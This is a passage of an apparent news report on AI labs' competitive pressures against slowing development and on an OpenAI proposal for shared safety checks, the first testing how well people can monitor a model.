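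Competition makes it even harder to wait for good evidence. The day before Anthropic announced its delays, Google DeepMind credited the latest advance in its Gemini models to AI that improves AI. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told staff in September that rivals might refuse to join a coordinated slowdown. Companies that do coordinate also risk antitrust lawsuits. TechSpot reports that public support for slowing down has already helped prompt one.

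OpenAI has since proposed that all developers accept the same checks before their models exceed agreed levels of capability. The first check would test how well people can monitor a model. OpenAI said that its own pause in training and evaluation put it at a competitive disadvantage. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary of the plan published on 1 December, the company has not yet said at what level the first check would apply or what a developer would have to show to pass it.
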